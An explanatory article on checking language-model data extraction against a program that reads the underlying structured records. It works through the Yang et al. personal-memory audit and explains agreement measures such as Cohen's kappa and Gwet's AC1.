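# Checking Language-Model Extraction Against a Direct Reading of the Structured Data

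## Reading the same record twice

Medical researchers use large language models to extract tumour sizes from pathology reports, and chemists use them to extract measurements from journal articles. Anyone relying on the results needs some idea of how often the model is wrong, and people usually find out by reading a sample of the documents themselves. When the text was written from structured data, they can instead have the model answer from the text and a short hand-written program answer from the data. The share of answers on which the two agree is evidence of how faithfully the model extracts.

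### Three nights of sleep

An invented example carries most of the vocabulary. Mara keeps a sleep diary on her phone, and the app stores it as JSON, a plain-text format that puts each value under a named field:

```json
{"person": "Mara", "source": "diary",
 "nights": [
   {"date": "2026-03-02", "sleep_hours": 7.5},
   {"date": "2026-03-03", "sleep_hours": 6.8},
   {"date": "2026-03-04", "sleep_hours": 7.0}]}
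```

This is a structured record, meaning data in named fields. The app also writes a sentence for Mara to read: "Mara slept 7.5 hours on Monday night, 6.8 on Tuesday and 7 on Wednesday." This sentence is a rendering, the natural-language text that a template or a language model produces from a structured record. A template is a fixed sentence with gaps for the numbers. A language model writes freer prose and has more chances to make mistakes.

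The question is on how many of the three nights Mara slept seven hours or more, and the allowed answers are "none or one", "two" and "three". The extractor, which is the language model that reads the rendering and gives one of these answers in a fixed format, returns "two". The direct readout, a deterministic program that uses no language model, counts the `sleep_hours` values of at least 7 (7.5 and 7.0 pass, 6.8 fails) and also returns "two".

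Both answers are atoms in the sense used in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026), which contains the main controlled audit of this kind. An atom is the single answer that one source gives to one question, or null if the source offers no answer. The extractor produces extracted atoms, and the direct readout produces readout atoms. Each cell pairs an extracted atom with a readout atom for the same person, question and source.

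Suppose Mara has two more sources. Her wristband logs when she falls asleep and wakes up, and its readout atom is "none or one". Her office timesheet holds nothing about sleep, so its readout atom is null. The wristband's prose gives clock times instead of hours, and the extractor returns null because it doesn't do the subtraction. This is a false null, a null from the extractor where the readout has an answer. The extractor also produces a false fill, an answer where the readout has null, when it returns "none or one" for the timesheet because Mara started work at six every morning.

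The agreement rate is the number of cells where the extracted atom *e* equals the readout atom *r*, divided by *N*, the number of cells compared. One of Mara's three cells matches, so the rate is 33%. In their audit, Yang and colleagues count a cell as a match when both atoms are null.

Neither reader could do this from the question alone. Both need a specification that says which sources bear on sleep, whether exactly seven hours counts, and how to treat a missing night. Mara slept exactly seven hours on Wednesday, so a model that takes "seven or more" to mean "more than seven" counts one night instead of two and chooses the wrong bin, even though it read every number correctly. A model that misreads 7.5 as 9.5 still answers "two", which is correct. Comparing atoms is therefore a fairly coarse test of reading, since a model can fail over a boundary rule or pass despite misreading a number.

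### Which link the audit tests

Suppose the wristband was right and Mara actually slept 7.4, 6.7 and 6.4 hours. She lay awake on Wednesday but wrote down 7 anyway. The ground truth, meaning the correct final answer, is then "none or one". The model and the program agree perfectly in the diary cell, but their answer is wrong about how Mara slept.

Something still has to turn several atoms into one answer. That is the job of the resolver, which here receives "two" from the diary, "none or one" from the wristband and null from the timesheet, provided the extraction went well. A resolver that favours wristbands over diaries gets Mara right. The whole chain looks like this:

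```
world → record → rendering → extracted atom → resolver → final answer
           └───────────────→ readout atom
```

Each arrow can introduce errors. People misremember and devices lose data on the way from the world to the record. A writer can round or leave out a field when turning the record into a rendering. The extractor can misread or miscount, and the resolver can choose the wrong source. An audit that compares the two atoms covers only the writing of the rendering and the extraction from it. Yang and colleagues wrote their renderings with fixed templates, which leave the writing little room to vary, so the audit mostly tests the extractor.

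A match rate is much harder to interpret when a language model both writes the text and extracts the values from it. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, Maliha and Kabir (2026) had a model turn 1,190 heart-disease records of 11 fields each into clinical narratives. A model then corrected the narratives against the records and extracted the values from them, and the pipeline compared those values field by field with the originals. Maliha and Kabir treat the average match of 94.61% as a measure of how well the narratives preserve the data, but it could just as well measure how accurately the model extracts values from them.

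Their breakdown suggests a more specific problem. They report 539 perfect records and 1,135 records at 90% or better. With eleven fields, a single mismatch gives 90.9%, so 596 records, about half, must have had exactly one. If errors had been scattered at random at the same overall rate, roughly a third of the records would have had a single mismatch. One or two troublesome fields seem a better explanation, and chest pain type may be one of them. A sample narrative in the paper describes chest pain "classified as type 4, indicative of typical angina", although the paper's own list of four categories puts "typical angina" first and "asymptomatic" fourth. An extractor could follow either the number or the words, and the consistency score alone cannot show whether a mismatch arose in writing the narrative or in extracting data from it.

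Using the comparison to grade the system that wrote the text is an older practice than using it to grade the extractor. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, tested systems that wrote basketball reports from tables of statistics. They trained an extraction model to find pairs such as a team and its points in the generated text, then checked what share of the extracted facts appeared in the table. This made sense only because they had first shown that the extractor was over 90% accurate on held-out data, though it recovered only about 60% of the relations that the tables supported. The calculation is the same when grading an extractor, so whether a mismatch counts as the writing system's error or the extractor's depends on which of them one already has reason to trust.

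### Four things "faithful" can mean

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" loosely. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) defines it as alignment with "the ground truth or source material", but for Mara's diary these are two different things. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) lists one use of the word for consistency with the input and another for an accurate account of the model's internal reasoning.

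An extracted atom can be judged by whether it matches the text, the record behind the text, or the world. It can also be judged by whether the model got it by reading the text, rather than by guessing or recalling it from training. An agreement rate directly measures only the match with the record. Drawing conclusions about the other three requires further assumptions.

Treating the program's answer as correct for the text assumes that the rendering carries every field the question needs, unaltered. If Mara's app rounds to whole hours, the sentence becomes "8, 7 and 7 hours". A careful reader would then answer "three", but the program still returns "two", so the audit records an error even though the extractor read its text correctly.

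An extraction that matches the record is true only if the record itself is right. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) clearly distinguishes being supported from being true. It splits an answer into claims and compares them with a reference *R*. Under its faithfulness criterion, the answer is a hallucination if *R* does not support every claim. Under its factual-correctness criterion, the answer is a hallucination only if *R* contradicts a claim or some specific claim is untrue. The two criteria give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that the short reference lacks.

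In one study, people labeled 900 question–answer pairs for factual correctness, and language models judged the same pairs. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge's labels were closer to the human ones when its prompt asked for factual correctness instead of support by the reference. Mara's diary is the reverse case, since "two" is false even though its source fully supports it. The timesheet's false fill, "none or one", happens to be true but is still an extraction error.

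The route is the hardest of the four to determine, because a right answer looks the same however the model reached it. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" whether it has just read a sentence containing the answer or one about snow. One could ask the model where it got the answer. In the paper's experiments, the four models' reports depended on internal state left over from answering, and swapping or deleting the document afterwards never changed them. The paper does not claim that such reports are accurate in general.

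In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define faithful citation partly by how the model produced the statement. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and the model uses them to answer. They call a citation faithful if the document was among those fetched, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. They found that up to 57% of citations failed the last condition. In those cases, the model had apparently produced the statement from memory and then looked for a document to fit.

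*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests how much memory helps models answer questions about a document they are given. It took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and made copies that replaced the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping sums and timelines consistent. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points even on questions whose answer was stated in the document. When models failed on an invented document, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so familiarity seems to help models read a document more often than it leads them to answer from memory instead.

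Using invented people guards quite well against recall, since no model has memorised anything about Mara, but it doesn't prevent guessing. In the testbed of Yang and colleagues, a method that opens no source and always gives each question's most common answer gets 57.1% of the final answers right, against 30.1% for random picks. Those figures are for final answers, not atoms, but they show that a method can score well above chance without reading anything when the answers come from a closed list.

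### What the audit saves

But the alternative is human evaluation, which Malin and colleagues call the gold standard but also expensive and subjective. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset drawn from hospital discharge summaries, three doctors compared extractions with the source text side by side. The planners expected 80% accuracy and accepted a margin of error of six percentage points, which requires at least 171 cases for each section of the summaries by the standard formula (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.06²). Halving the margin would require four times as many. In *MemoReason*, fifteen people spent around 200 hours checking and correcting the annotations for 100 documents, even though an AI agent had written the first draft.

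Human labels are also less reliable than the term "gold standard" suggests. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), human raters of medical reports reached agreement scores of 0.88 for Dutch reports on neurodegenerative disease, 0.73 for English reports on soft-tissue tumours and 0.68 for Dutch reports on the same tumours. The best models scored 0.85, 0.76 and 0.70 on the same three sets. Once a model agrees with the labels as closely as the raters agree with each other, the labels are of little use for telling which remaining errors are the model's.

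Sometimes the labels are wrong. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) reports that two annotators reviewed every record from 22 papers. In a number of cases where the model's output differed from their labels, a second look at the article showed that the model was right. The labels were then audited and revised, which was sensible, but it means that the model's output influenced the labels used to evaluate it.

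A direct readout needs no such labels. It does need human judgement, but only once, in writing the specification, which anybody can inspect. The program can then read another thousand cells at almost no extra cost, though the model's reading still costs money. Yang and colleagues compared 43,200 cells. The program also returns the same atoms on every run.

Language models can return different answers to the same query, as *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) points out. Yang and colleagues avoided this by storing every model output and replaying it from disk. The direct reading and the stored outputs are therefore exactly repeatable, but a fresh run of the extractor could produce a somewhat different rate. Repeatability also doesn't protect against mistakes that both readings share, such as a bad rule in the specification.

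### What has to exist first

The method needs a structured record behind the text, and most documents, such as letters and witness statements, do not have one. A doctor writes a discharge summary from memory, conversation and a dozen screens. Yang and colleagues concede that readout atoms are "not normally available in naturalistic data" unless somebody annotates the text by hand or instruments the people in it. They had such atoms because they generated their people, events and documents themselves, which they did for a different reason: real personal data with a verifiable account of what people did is hard to obtain. Anyone who already has the record has little need for a model to read the text, so the audit is easiest to run where extraction is least useful, and its result has to be applied to texts that nobody can check in the same way.

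The text also has to come from the record and include the fields that the question needs; it is not enough for both to cover the same events. Basketball has plenty of records and texts, but as Wiseman and colleagues note, a professional game report mentions only a fraction of the 628 entries in a typical game's table. A direct readout of the table would answer questions that the report doesn't cover, and the extractor's correct nulls would be counted as errors. The example printed in their paper has a worse problem. In the report, the Atlanta Hawks beat the Miami Heat 103–95, but the table beside it gives the Heat 103 points and the Hawks 95. The team labels in the table seem to have been swapped. A model that read the report correctly would be marked wrong about the winner, and a direct readout could not detect the mistake.

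## Where the model and the program agreed and disagreed

Yang and colleagues compared an extractor, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, with a direct readout by hand-written Python functions. The two gave the same atom in 93.08% of 43,200 cells. Yang and colleagues generated four batches of 480 invented people, each batch from its own random seed (the number that starts a random generator), and kept 120 people from each batch for testing. Each person has five sources and 18 multiple-choice questions about the past 7, 14 or 30 days, which gives 120 × 4 × 18 × 5 = 43,200 cells.

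The five sources are a planner, a daily self-report, an "objective log" of payments and working hours, a device log from a fitness tracker, and a profile in which the person describes long-standing habits.

For Taylor Ellis, an accountant among the test people, one question is what share of meals over 30 days were home-cooked: under 40%, 40 to 69%, or 70% and above. The program adds up the 30 daily self-reports, gets 67 home-cooked meals out of 93, or 72.0%, and returns "70 or more". GPT-5.4 read the same 30 days as prose and chose the same bin. It also matched the program on the other four sources: the profile ("40 to 69"), the planner and the objective log (both "70 or more"), and the device log, which has no data on food, so the model and the program both returned null. On the self-reports, the model would still have matched if it had counted twenty home-cooked meals too many, but missing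 two would have lowered the share to 69.9% and caused a mismatch.

The other 6.92% of cells amounts to about 2,990 disagreements. Each source has 8,640 cells, so its agreement rate also gives a count:

| Source | Agreement rate | Disagreements (approx.) | Share of all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 91.24% | 757 | 25% |
| Planner | 96.28% | 321 | 11% |
| Self-report | 96.20% | 328 | 11% |
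| Objective log | 86.46% | 1,170 | 39% |
| Device log | 95.20% | 415 | 14% |

The objective log comes last, even though Yang and colleagues designed it to be the most accurate source about what people did. This may be because its records are harder to turn into answers, though Yang and colleagues don't test that. On one day, Taylor's self-report gives "9.8 hours" of work, while the objective log gives a work block from 09:00 to 18:24, which a reader has to convert to 9.4 hours before comparing it with any limit. The log also records food deliveries but no groceries or cooking, so a reader needs some rule for inferring home cooking from the deliveries.

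The rate barely depends on the sample of people, ranging from 92.66% to 93.94% across the four seeds. It is 93.02% for the third of test people with stable habits, 93.81% for the third whose habits change partway through the month, and 92.40% for the third who describe themselves differently from how they behave.

### Matches between two nulls

Some matches between two nulls depend on reading the source, since a model has to look through a planner to see that it contains no bedtimes. Other matches require no reading because, under the extraction prompt, the model must write null wherever a map of which sources bear on which questions has no entry.

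The paper doesn't print that map. It does print a similar table for a different prompt, one that has models answer the questions outright, and this table marks 67 of the 90 question–source pairs as relevant. Suppose that the extraction map is the same, and that the model and the program both returned null for the other 23 pairs every time. Those pairs then supply 23 × 480 = 11,040 automatic matches, and all 2,990 disagreements fall in the remaining 32,160 cells:

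```
1 − 2,990 / 32,160 ≈ 90.7%
```

The 90.7% figure is a reconstruction and does not appear in the paper, but Yang and colleagues do report separate rates that exclude nulls. GPT-5.4's rates are 90.9% for people with stable habits, 92.0% for those whose habits change and 90.9% for those whose words and behaviour differ. Their average is 91.3%, slightly above the reconstructed figure.

The paper gives a rate without nulls for each question, and the relevance table gives the number of sources that bear on it. Weighting the rates by those numbers is a better check on the extraction map. The weighted averages for the three groups are 90.9%, 92.0% and 91.0%, almost exactly the published totals. A plain average over the 18 questions fits worse, at 91.4%, 92.8% and 91.0%. So the extraction map probably matches the relevance table, or very nearly does.

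Where there was something to read, the model and the program differed about one time in eleven, compared with one in fourteen for the headline rate. The correction is modest overall but large for some sources. The table marks the self-report as relevant to all 18 questions, so its 96.2% agreement does not change. It marks the objective log as relevant to only 11. If all the log's disagreements fall within those 11, its agreement drops from 86.5% to about 78%. The same calculation lowers the profile from 91.2% to about 87%, the device log from 95.2% to 92%, and the planner from 96.3% to 95.5%. For extracting answers from payment and timesheet text, the 78% is more relevant than the overall 93%.

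### Which questions look worst

Yang and colleagues single out three questions on which agreement was between 81% and 84%. A2 is the number of days on which the person worked more than nine hours. F2 is whether the person exercised on days when the tracker recorded no workout. G2 is whether the person's social activities were voluntary or obligatory.

Excluding nulls changes the order. The next table leaves them out and gives percent agreement with the direct readout. Each entry has three rates, for people with stable habits, people with changing habits, and people whose words and behaviour differ. The questions with the lowest GPT-5.4 average come first.

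| Question | Relevant sources | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3: bedtime within 20 minutes of target | 2 | 76.9 / 92.2 / 71.2 | 77.8 / 94.4 / 74.4 |
| F2: exercise on days when the tracker shows none | 5 | 77.1 / 82.9 / 84.0 | 68.9 / 72.0 / 75.4 |
| A2: days with over 9 hours of work | 5 | 87.4 / 86.2 / 77.2 | 92.8 / 92.6 / 76.4 |
| G2: voluntary or obligatory social activity | 4 | 86.1 / 86.2 / 84.4 | 90.9 / 88.0 / 83.5 |
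| E1: common factor on nights up past midnight | 4 | 88.1 / 86.1 / 82.5 | 73.3 / 72.8 / 70.8 |
| B3: weekend work compared with profile | 4 | 83.6 / 83.5 / 95.0 | 78.8 / 80.8 / 85.5 |
| E2: long work on days of skipped exercise | 5 | 88.5 / 89.8 / 94.7 | 89.5 / 89.9 / 96.4 |
| D1: trend in social activity | 3 | 92.5 / 91.9 / 89.6 | 94.4 / 92.7 / 91.7 |
| F1: unplanned social days | 4 | 91.6 / 92.3 / 96.0 | 92.2 / 92.7 / 98.1 |
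| A1: nights with 7 hours of sleep or more | 4 | 92.0 / 93.9 / 99.2 | 91.6 / 93.9 / 99.5 |
| A3: share of meals cooked at home | 4 | 99.2 / 98.0 / 88.8 | 98.3 / 98.6 / 95.5 |
| F3: work on days without a timesheet | 4 | 93.1 / 96.6 / 96.9 | 83.8 / 90.2 / 95.2 |
| B2: exercise frequency compared with profile | 5 | 95.8 / 95.9 / 96.8 | 97.1 / 97.0 / 99.0 |
| Ctrl2: nights under 6 hours, past week | 3 | 99.4 / 99.4 / 93.2 | 98.8 / 97.9 / 94.2 |
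| C2: share of social plans carried out | 3 | 98.3 / 98.4 / 96.5 | 98.8 / 99.0 / 95.4 |
| Ctrl1: days eating outside food, past week | 3 | 98.5 / 97.5 / 97.7 | 78.5 / 80.2 / 76.9 |
| G1: deliberate or incidental exercise | 3 | 97.9 / 99.4 / 97.9 | 98.5 / 99.2 / 99.8 |
| D2: meals compared with profile | 2 | 99.4 / 100.0 / 96.2 | 100.0 / 99.4 / 98.8 |

The bedtime question, C3, now has the lowest agreement, though Yang and colleagues don't list it as a weak spot. Only the self-report and the device log are relevant to it, so three of its five cells per person are free matches. Averaging 80% on those two sources with 100% on the other three gives 92%, which looks high. A2 and F2 have no free matches of this kind, because the table marks all five sources as relevant to them.

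G2, by contrast, scores lower with nulls included (81% to 84%) than without them (85.6% on average). Adding pairs of nulls can only raise an agreement rate, so the count with nulls must also include disagreements that the count without them omits. These are most likely false fills, whose readout atom is null.

G2 appears to contain at least roughly a hundred false fills. It has 2,400 cells, so an agreement rate of 84% or less means at least 384 disagreements. With four relevant sources, the readout can have an answer for at most 1,920 of those cells, and at 85.6% agreement they contain at most about 277 disagreements. The remaining hundred or more would be false fills. The same subtraction over the whole audit leaves about 180, so G2 could account for most of them. These figures are inferred, and they assume that "non-null" in the paper means that the readout has an answer. If Yang and colleagues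 also dropped cells where only the model returned null, some of the hundred could be false nulls.

The prompt may have made false fills more likely. In their worked example, Yang and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as reading each source in isolation, but the prompt they print includes all five sources and calls for all 90 atoms at once. Although the prompt includes an instruction not to merge evidence across sources, a model that has just read about a family obligation in the self-report might still use it to interpret a restaurant bill in the objective log, which the program treats only as a payment.

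### A second model on the same texts

Yang and colleagues repeated the extraction with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It matched the program about two percentage points less often than GPT-5.4 did in all three groups (88.6%, 89.8% and 88.9%, excluding nulls). The question rates do not support the conclusion that Gemini is a slightly weaker reader.

Most of the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 comes from five questions. Gemini is 17 to 21 points behind on Ctrl1, 12 to 15 behind on E1 and 8 to 11 behind on F2, with smaller losses on F3 and B3. Across the other thirteen questions, its agreement with the program is about one point higher than GPT-5.4's. It is 5 to 6 points ahead on long working days (A2) for people with stable or changing habits, and nearly 7 ahead on home cooking (A3) for people whose words and behaviour differ.

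The Ctrl1 result is the strangest. Yang and colleagues included Ctrl1 as an easy control question, and GPT-5.4 matches the program on about 98% of its cells. They note that the gap is nearly the same across groups of people and suggest that Gemini's extraction has a structural weakness. They also report that Gemini produces more false nulls, which they interpret as caution under uncertainty.

Those two observations may be connected. Three sources bear on Ctrl1, so Gemini disagreeing with the program on one of them for about 60% of people would produce the 20-point loss. That source could plausibly be the planner. Its food entries include phrases like "Home-cooked food prioritized", and it isn't obvious that this answers how many days somebody ate food from outside. A model that extracted only clear answers would return null, and the audit would count this as an error, though a human reader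 might well defend it. Checking this would require the extracted atoms, which Yang and colleagues have released.

Two extractors can therefore have similar averages despite large differences in their output. These differences can have little effect on later steps, since replacing GPT-5.4's atoms with Gemini's lowered the best resolver's accuracy by only 0.7 points. But the overall rates would be a poor basis for choosing between these models to find out how many days a person ate out.

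### What the hard questions have in common

The paper shows which questions have low agreement. It doesn't sort the disagreements by cause, so any explanation of why these questions are hard is partly conjecture.

It is fairly clear that almost none of the questions in the personal-memory audit can be answered by copying. The model usually has to find the relevant days, do some arithmetic on them and choose a bin. For comparison, *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark on interpreting recordings of the brain's electrical activity, uses a model to turn free-form reports into JSON. An independent auditor checked 10,250 extractions from its sleep-assessment portion, judging only whether each one faithfully gave the answer explicitly stated in the report, and agreed with 99.10% of them.

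Counting is an obvious possible cause of the disagreements, and there is good evidence that it causes errors in other tasks. *OpenQlaw* (2026), a study of an assistant for analysing microscope images of very thin materials, gave a model identical observations as raw text, as a structured record, or with access to a counting program. Replacing the text with the structured record improved exact counting by only 0.02, with a 95% interval that included zero. Adding the counting program improved it by a further 0.58. The model's own counts became much less reliable beyond about 15 items, and 43% of them were multiples of five, which suggests that it was estimating.

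If a model counts just as badly from a structured record, a wrong count from prose in the audit is weak evidence of how well it understands prose. Yang and colleagues could have separated counting errors from reading errors by giving GPT-5.4 the JSON, but they report no such test.

The input size at which models start to miscount varies a lot. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), a program calculated the correct answers from logs of an agent's actions. A model given the full log fell from 100% to 80% accuracy on the same counting task as the average number of events rose from 14 to 53. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) found that numerical summaries of social media posts got worse once the input passed 500 posts, even for the strongest models.

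The audit gives only mixed support to the idea that difficulty with counting explains the disagreements. GPT-5.4 does very well on the two control questions, which cover just seven days. But it also gets 98% or 99% on home cooking for two of the three groups, which can mean adding up more than 90 meals. It had plenty of room to do the sums, since it wrote an average of about 43,000 tokens (word fragments) per person in a sample of 33 calls. Nights with seven hours of sleep (A1) and days with more than nine hours of work (A2) both require comparing a count over 30 days with a limit. Counting alone can't explain why, for people whose words and behaviour differ, GPT-5.4 gets 99.2% on A1 but only 77.2% on A2.

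Thresholds could explain some of it. A small error changes the atom only when the true value is near a cut-off, as with Taylor's 72%. *Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025) describes earlier findings that models' errors on questions about durations are disproportionately off by exactly one. In the audit, undercounting by one day wouldn't change the answer for somebody with 15 long working days, but it would for somebody with eight, where the top bin begins. A group with more people near the cut-offs will therefore have a lower agreement rate even if the model reads its data just as well. The audit doesn't report how far people are from the cut-offs.

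The bedtime question also requires comparing times across midnight, but this is probably not the main difficulty. If the target is 23:50 and the bedtime is 00:10, the bedtime has to be treated as 24:10, or the person seems to have gone to bed almost a day early. The instructions in the paper state this rule, and GPT-5.4 reaches 92.2% on the same question for people whose habits change.

The answer labels for C3 are a more likely cause of disagreement. One of them is "within 20 minutes of the target on more than half the nights". Under the published rule for the ground truth, this label is also the default when neither late nor early nights make up more than half. For someone who was on time on six nights out of fourteen, late on five and early on three, the rule returns this label even though fewer than half the nights were on time. If the labels are read literally, none of them is correct.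 If the direct readout applies the same rule to each source, and the extraction instructions don't mention the default, some of the disagreements on C3 come from the label's misleading wording.

Missing days raise similar problems. If a tracker recorded 22 nights out of 30 and 15 of them reached seven hours, the plain count of 15 falls in the bin for 10 to 19 nights, but scaling up to 30 nights gives about 20.5, which falls in the next bin. For questions answered directly, the prompt instructs the model to scale up, but the paper doesn't specify whether the Python readout does so too. F2 is even stranger because the relevance table lists the profile as one of its sources, and a general description of someone's exercise habits can't show whether they worked out on a particular Tuesday when the tracker recorded nothing. Any atom from the profile therefore depends on a convention, which the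 model has to guess unless it is written down.

Results from the second extractor give some support to the idea that the program's rules caused the disagreements. On C3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini show nearly the same pattern, with low agreement with the program for two groups and above 92% for the third. On A2, agreement falls to about 77% for both models among people whose words and behaviour differ. The models come from different companies and could share a weakness in arithmetic, but they could also share a sensible interpretation of the question that differs from the one in the program's rules. On E1 and Ctrl1, only Gemini has low agreement, so those results look more like differences between the models.

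The program could also be wrong in places. Yang and colleagues had the code for the final answers, which are the ground truth, rewritten independently, and the two versions agreed on all 34,560 labels. They report no equivalent check of the readout atoms, so the 2,990 disagreements may not all be mistakes by GPT-5.4. Reading a few dozen of the disagreeing cells for each hard question would resolve much of this uncertainty.

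### How the result has aged

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview on 19 February 2026 (*Gemini 3.1 Pro*), and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*). Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the audit with later models, so the 93% figure covers one extractor with one set of instructions at one point in time.

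*The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) is the closest later comparison of a program with a model, though its design is rather different. It tested several ways of turning printed directory pages into data. One used a deterministic parser on machine-read text, and another gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the same text along with the page image. Measured against a cleaned set of reference records, the parser had higher precision (how much of its output was correct) and recall (how much of the reference it recovered). But the parser also had to extract its data from a printed page, so it wasn't a direct reading of structured data. The language model is also older than either of those in the personal-memory audit, so the result is weak evidence about whether newer models would match the parser.

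*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) shows more clearly where disagreements remain. It tested models from 2026 on extracting results tables from ten research papers. All of them copied numbers into JSON reliably, and they differed mainly over which rows to include and how to write method names. In one table, some models left out several variants of a method, apparently taking them for side experiments, while others extracted every row. The numbers were right in either case, and the disagreement was about what the task required.

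## Scoring agreement: chance, matching rules and sampling error

If nearly every cell in an audit has the same correct answer, a model can match the program almost every time by giving that answer without reading anything. For this reason, researchers often report Cohen's kappa alongside the raw agreement rate. Kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far two readers agree beyond what one would expect if they answered independently, each with its own usual mix of answers:

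```
p_o = matching cells / all cells
p_e = sum over labels k of (first reader's share of k) × (second reader's share of k)
κ   = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
```

Here p_o is the raw agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when two readers always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

An invented audit of 286 yes-or-no cells shows how far apart the two measures can be:

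| | Program: yes | Program: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 283 | 1 |
| Model: no | 1 | 1 |

Raw agreement is 284/286, or 99.3%. The model and the program each answer "yes" 284 times and "no" twice, so:

```
p_e = (284/286)² + (2/286)² ≈ 0.9861
κ   = (0.9930 − 0.9861) / (1 − 0.9861) ≈ 0.50
```

Chance alone would produce about 282 matches in the 286 cells. The two readers matched on 284, which is two of the four possible matches beyond chance. A single cell can change kappa substantially. If the model had answered "yes" in the one cell where both answered "no", raw agreement would fall only to 99.0%, but kappa would drop to just below zero. With an even mix of answers (142 cells both "yes", 142 both "no", and one split each way), the same 99.3% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.99.

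### Four models reading trial records

The same pair of values, 99.3% and 0.50, occurs in real data. In *From API to Action*, Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026) used 67 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of clinical studies, that all tested a weak electrical current through the scalp as a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Llama 4 Maverick from Meta and o4-mini-high from OpenAI) each read the trial descriptions once and filled in the same JSON form. The study had no direct readout, so Young and colleagues compared the models with each other in pairs, and then with an expert.

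The field with 99.3% agreement records whether the trial used brain stimulation. Three models answered "Yes" for 66 trials and "Unknown" for the same remaining one, while Llama answered "Yes" for all 67. The three pairs without Llama have a kappa of 1. The three pairs with Llama match on 66 of 67 trials but have a kappa of 0, because agreement with a reader that always gives the same answer can't exceed the agreement expected by chance. The average kappa across the six pairs is 0.50, although no pair has a kappa near that value. Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two readers, is 0.66 on the same answers. All 67 trials did use stimulation, so Llama was the only model that got every trial right, even though its pairs had a kappa of 0.

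On another field, whether the stimulation was non-invasive, every pair of models agreed on every trial that both had answered. Chance agreement is also 1, so kappa is 0/0. Young and colleagues sensibly mark it as undefined rather than perfect.

The expert, one of the paper's authors and a specialist in brain stimulation, annotated all 67 trials from the same text the models had read. A second author independently annotated 20 of them and agreed on every categorical field. Against the expert's annotations, the models averaged 98.9% accuracy on whether stimulation was present, 96.6% on whether it was non-invasive, 93.7% on its type and 95.5% on the brain region it targeted. But all four models labelled a trial that also involved surgically implanted electrodes as non-invasive, even though each had quoted the sentence that mentioned the implants. This was the only invasive trial, so the models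 identified no invasive trials, a failure that can't be seen from the annotators' 100% agreement or the models' 96.6% accuracy.

### What kappa depends on

Kappa is easier to interpret when the sample is balanced. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the personal-memory audit) used a language model to judge whether statements drawn from other models were valid knowledge. Machine-learning researchers then checked 96 of its verdicts blind, 48 acceptances and 48 rejections. They agreed with 47 of the acceptances and 39 of the rejections, or 89.6% overall. Because the judge's verdicts in this sample were evenly split, chance agreement is 0.50 whatever mix of answers the researchers gave, and kappa is 0.79.

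The kappa of 0.79 depends partly on the mix of accepted and rejected statements in the sample, not only on how reliable the judge's verdicts are. If the judge had accepted 99% of the statements, and its acceptances and rejections were each wrong as often as before, agreement in a random sample would rise to 97.8% but kappa would fall to 0.41.

Extraction seems much worse in an older study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues, 2025), in which models extracted 24 variables from 112 studies in late 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, matching the human coding 72.14% of the time with a kappa of 0.31. That model is long out of date, so the result is only of historical interest. Fourteen of the paper's kappas, covering all three models, also fit the formula 1 − 1/(2p_o), where p_o is the agreement rate. The formula comes from setting chance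 agreement to p_o² + (1 − p_o)², which uses the agreement rate as each reader's share of "correct" answers. A kappa calculated this way is just the agreement rate on another scale. It doesn't account for the mix of labels, so it makes no sense to compare 0.31 with 0.79.

### Objections to kappa and some alternatives

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), for example, reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although its two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and on all 14 for the second. The second zero is probably a software default. It can't have come from the formula, which gives 1 for perfect agreement, or 0/0 if every score is identical.

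A popular alternative is AC1, introduced by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

```
p_e = [sum over labels k of π_k × (1 − π_k)] / (K − 1)
```

K is the number of labels and π_k is the average of the two readers' shares of label k. In the invented audit, chance agreement is 0.014 under AC1 instead of 0.986 under kappa, and AC1 is 0.99. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 on the grounds that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one category dominates. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes AC1 as more stable for imbalanced classes.

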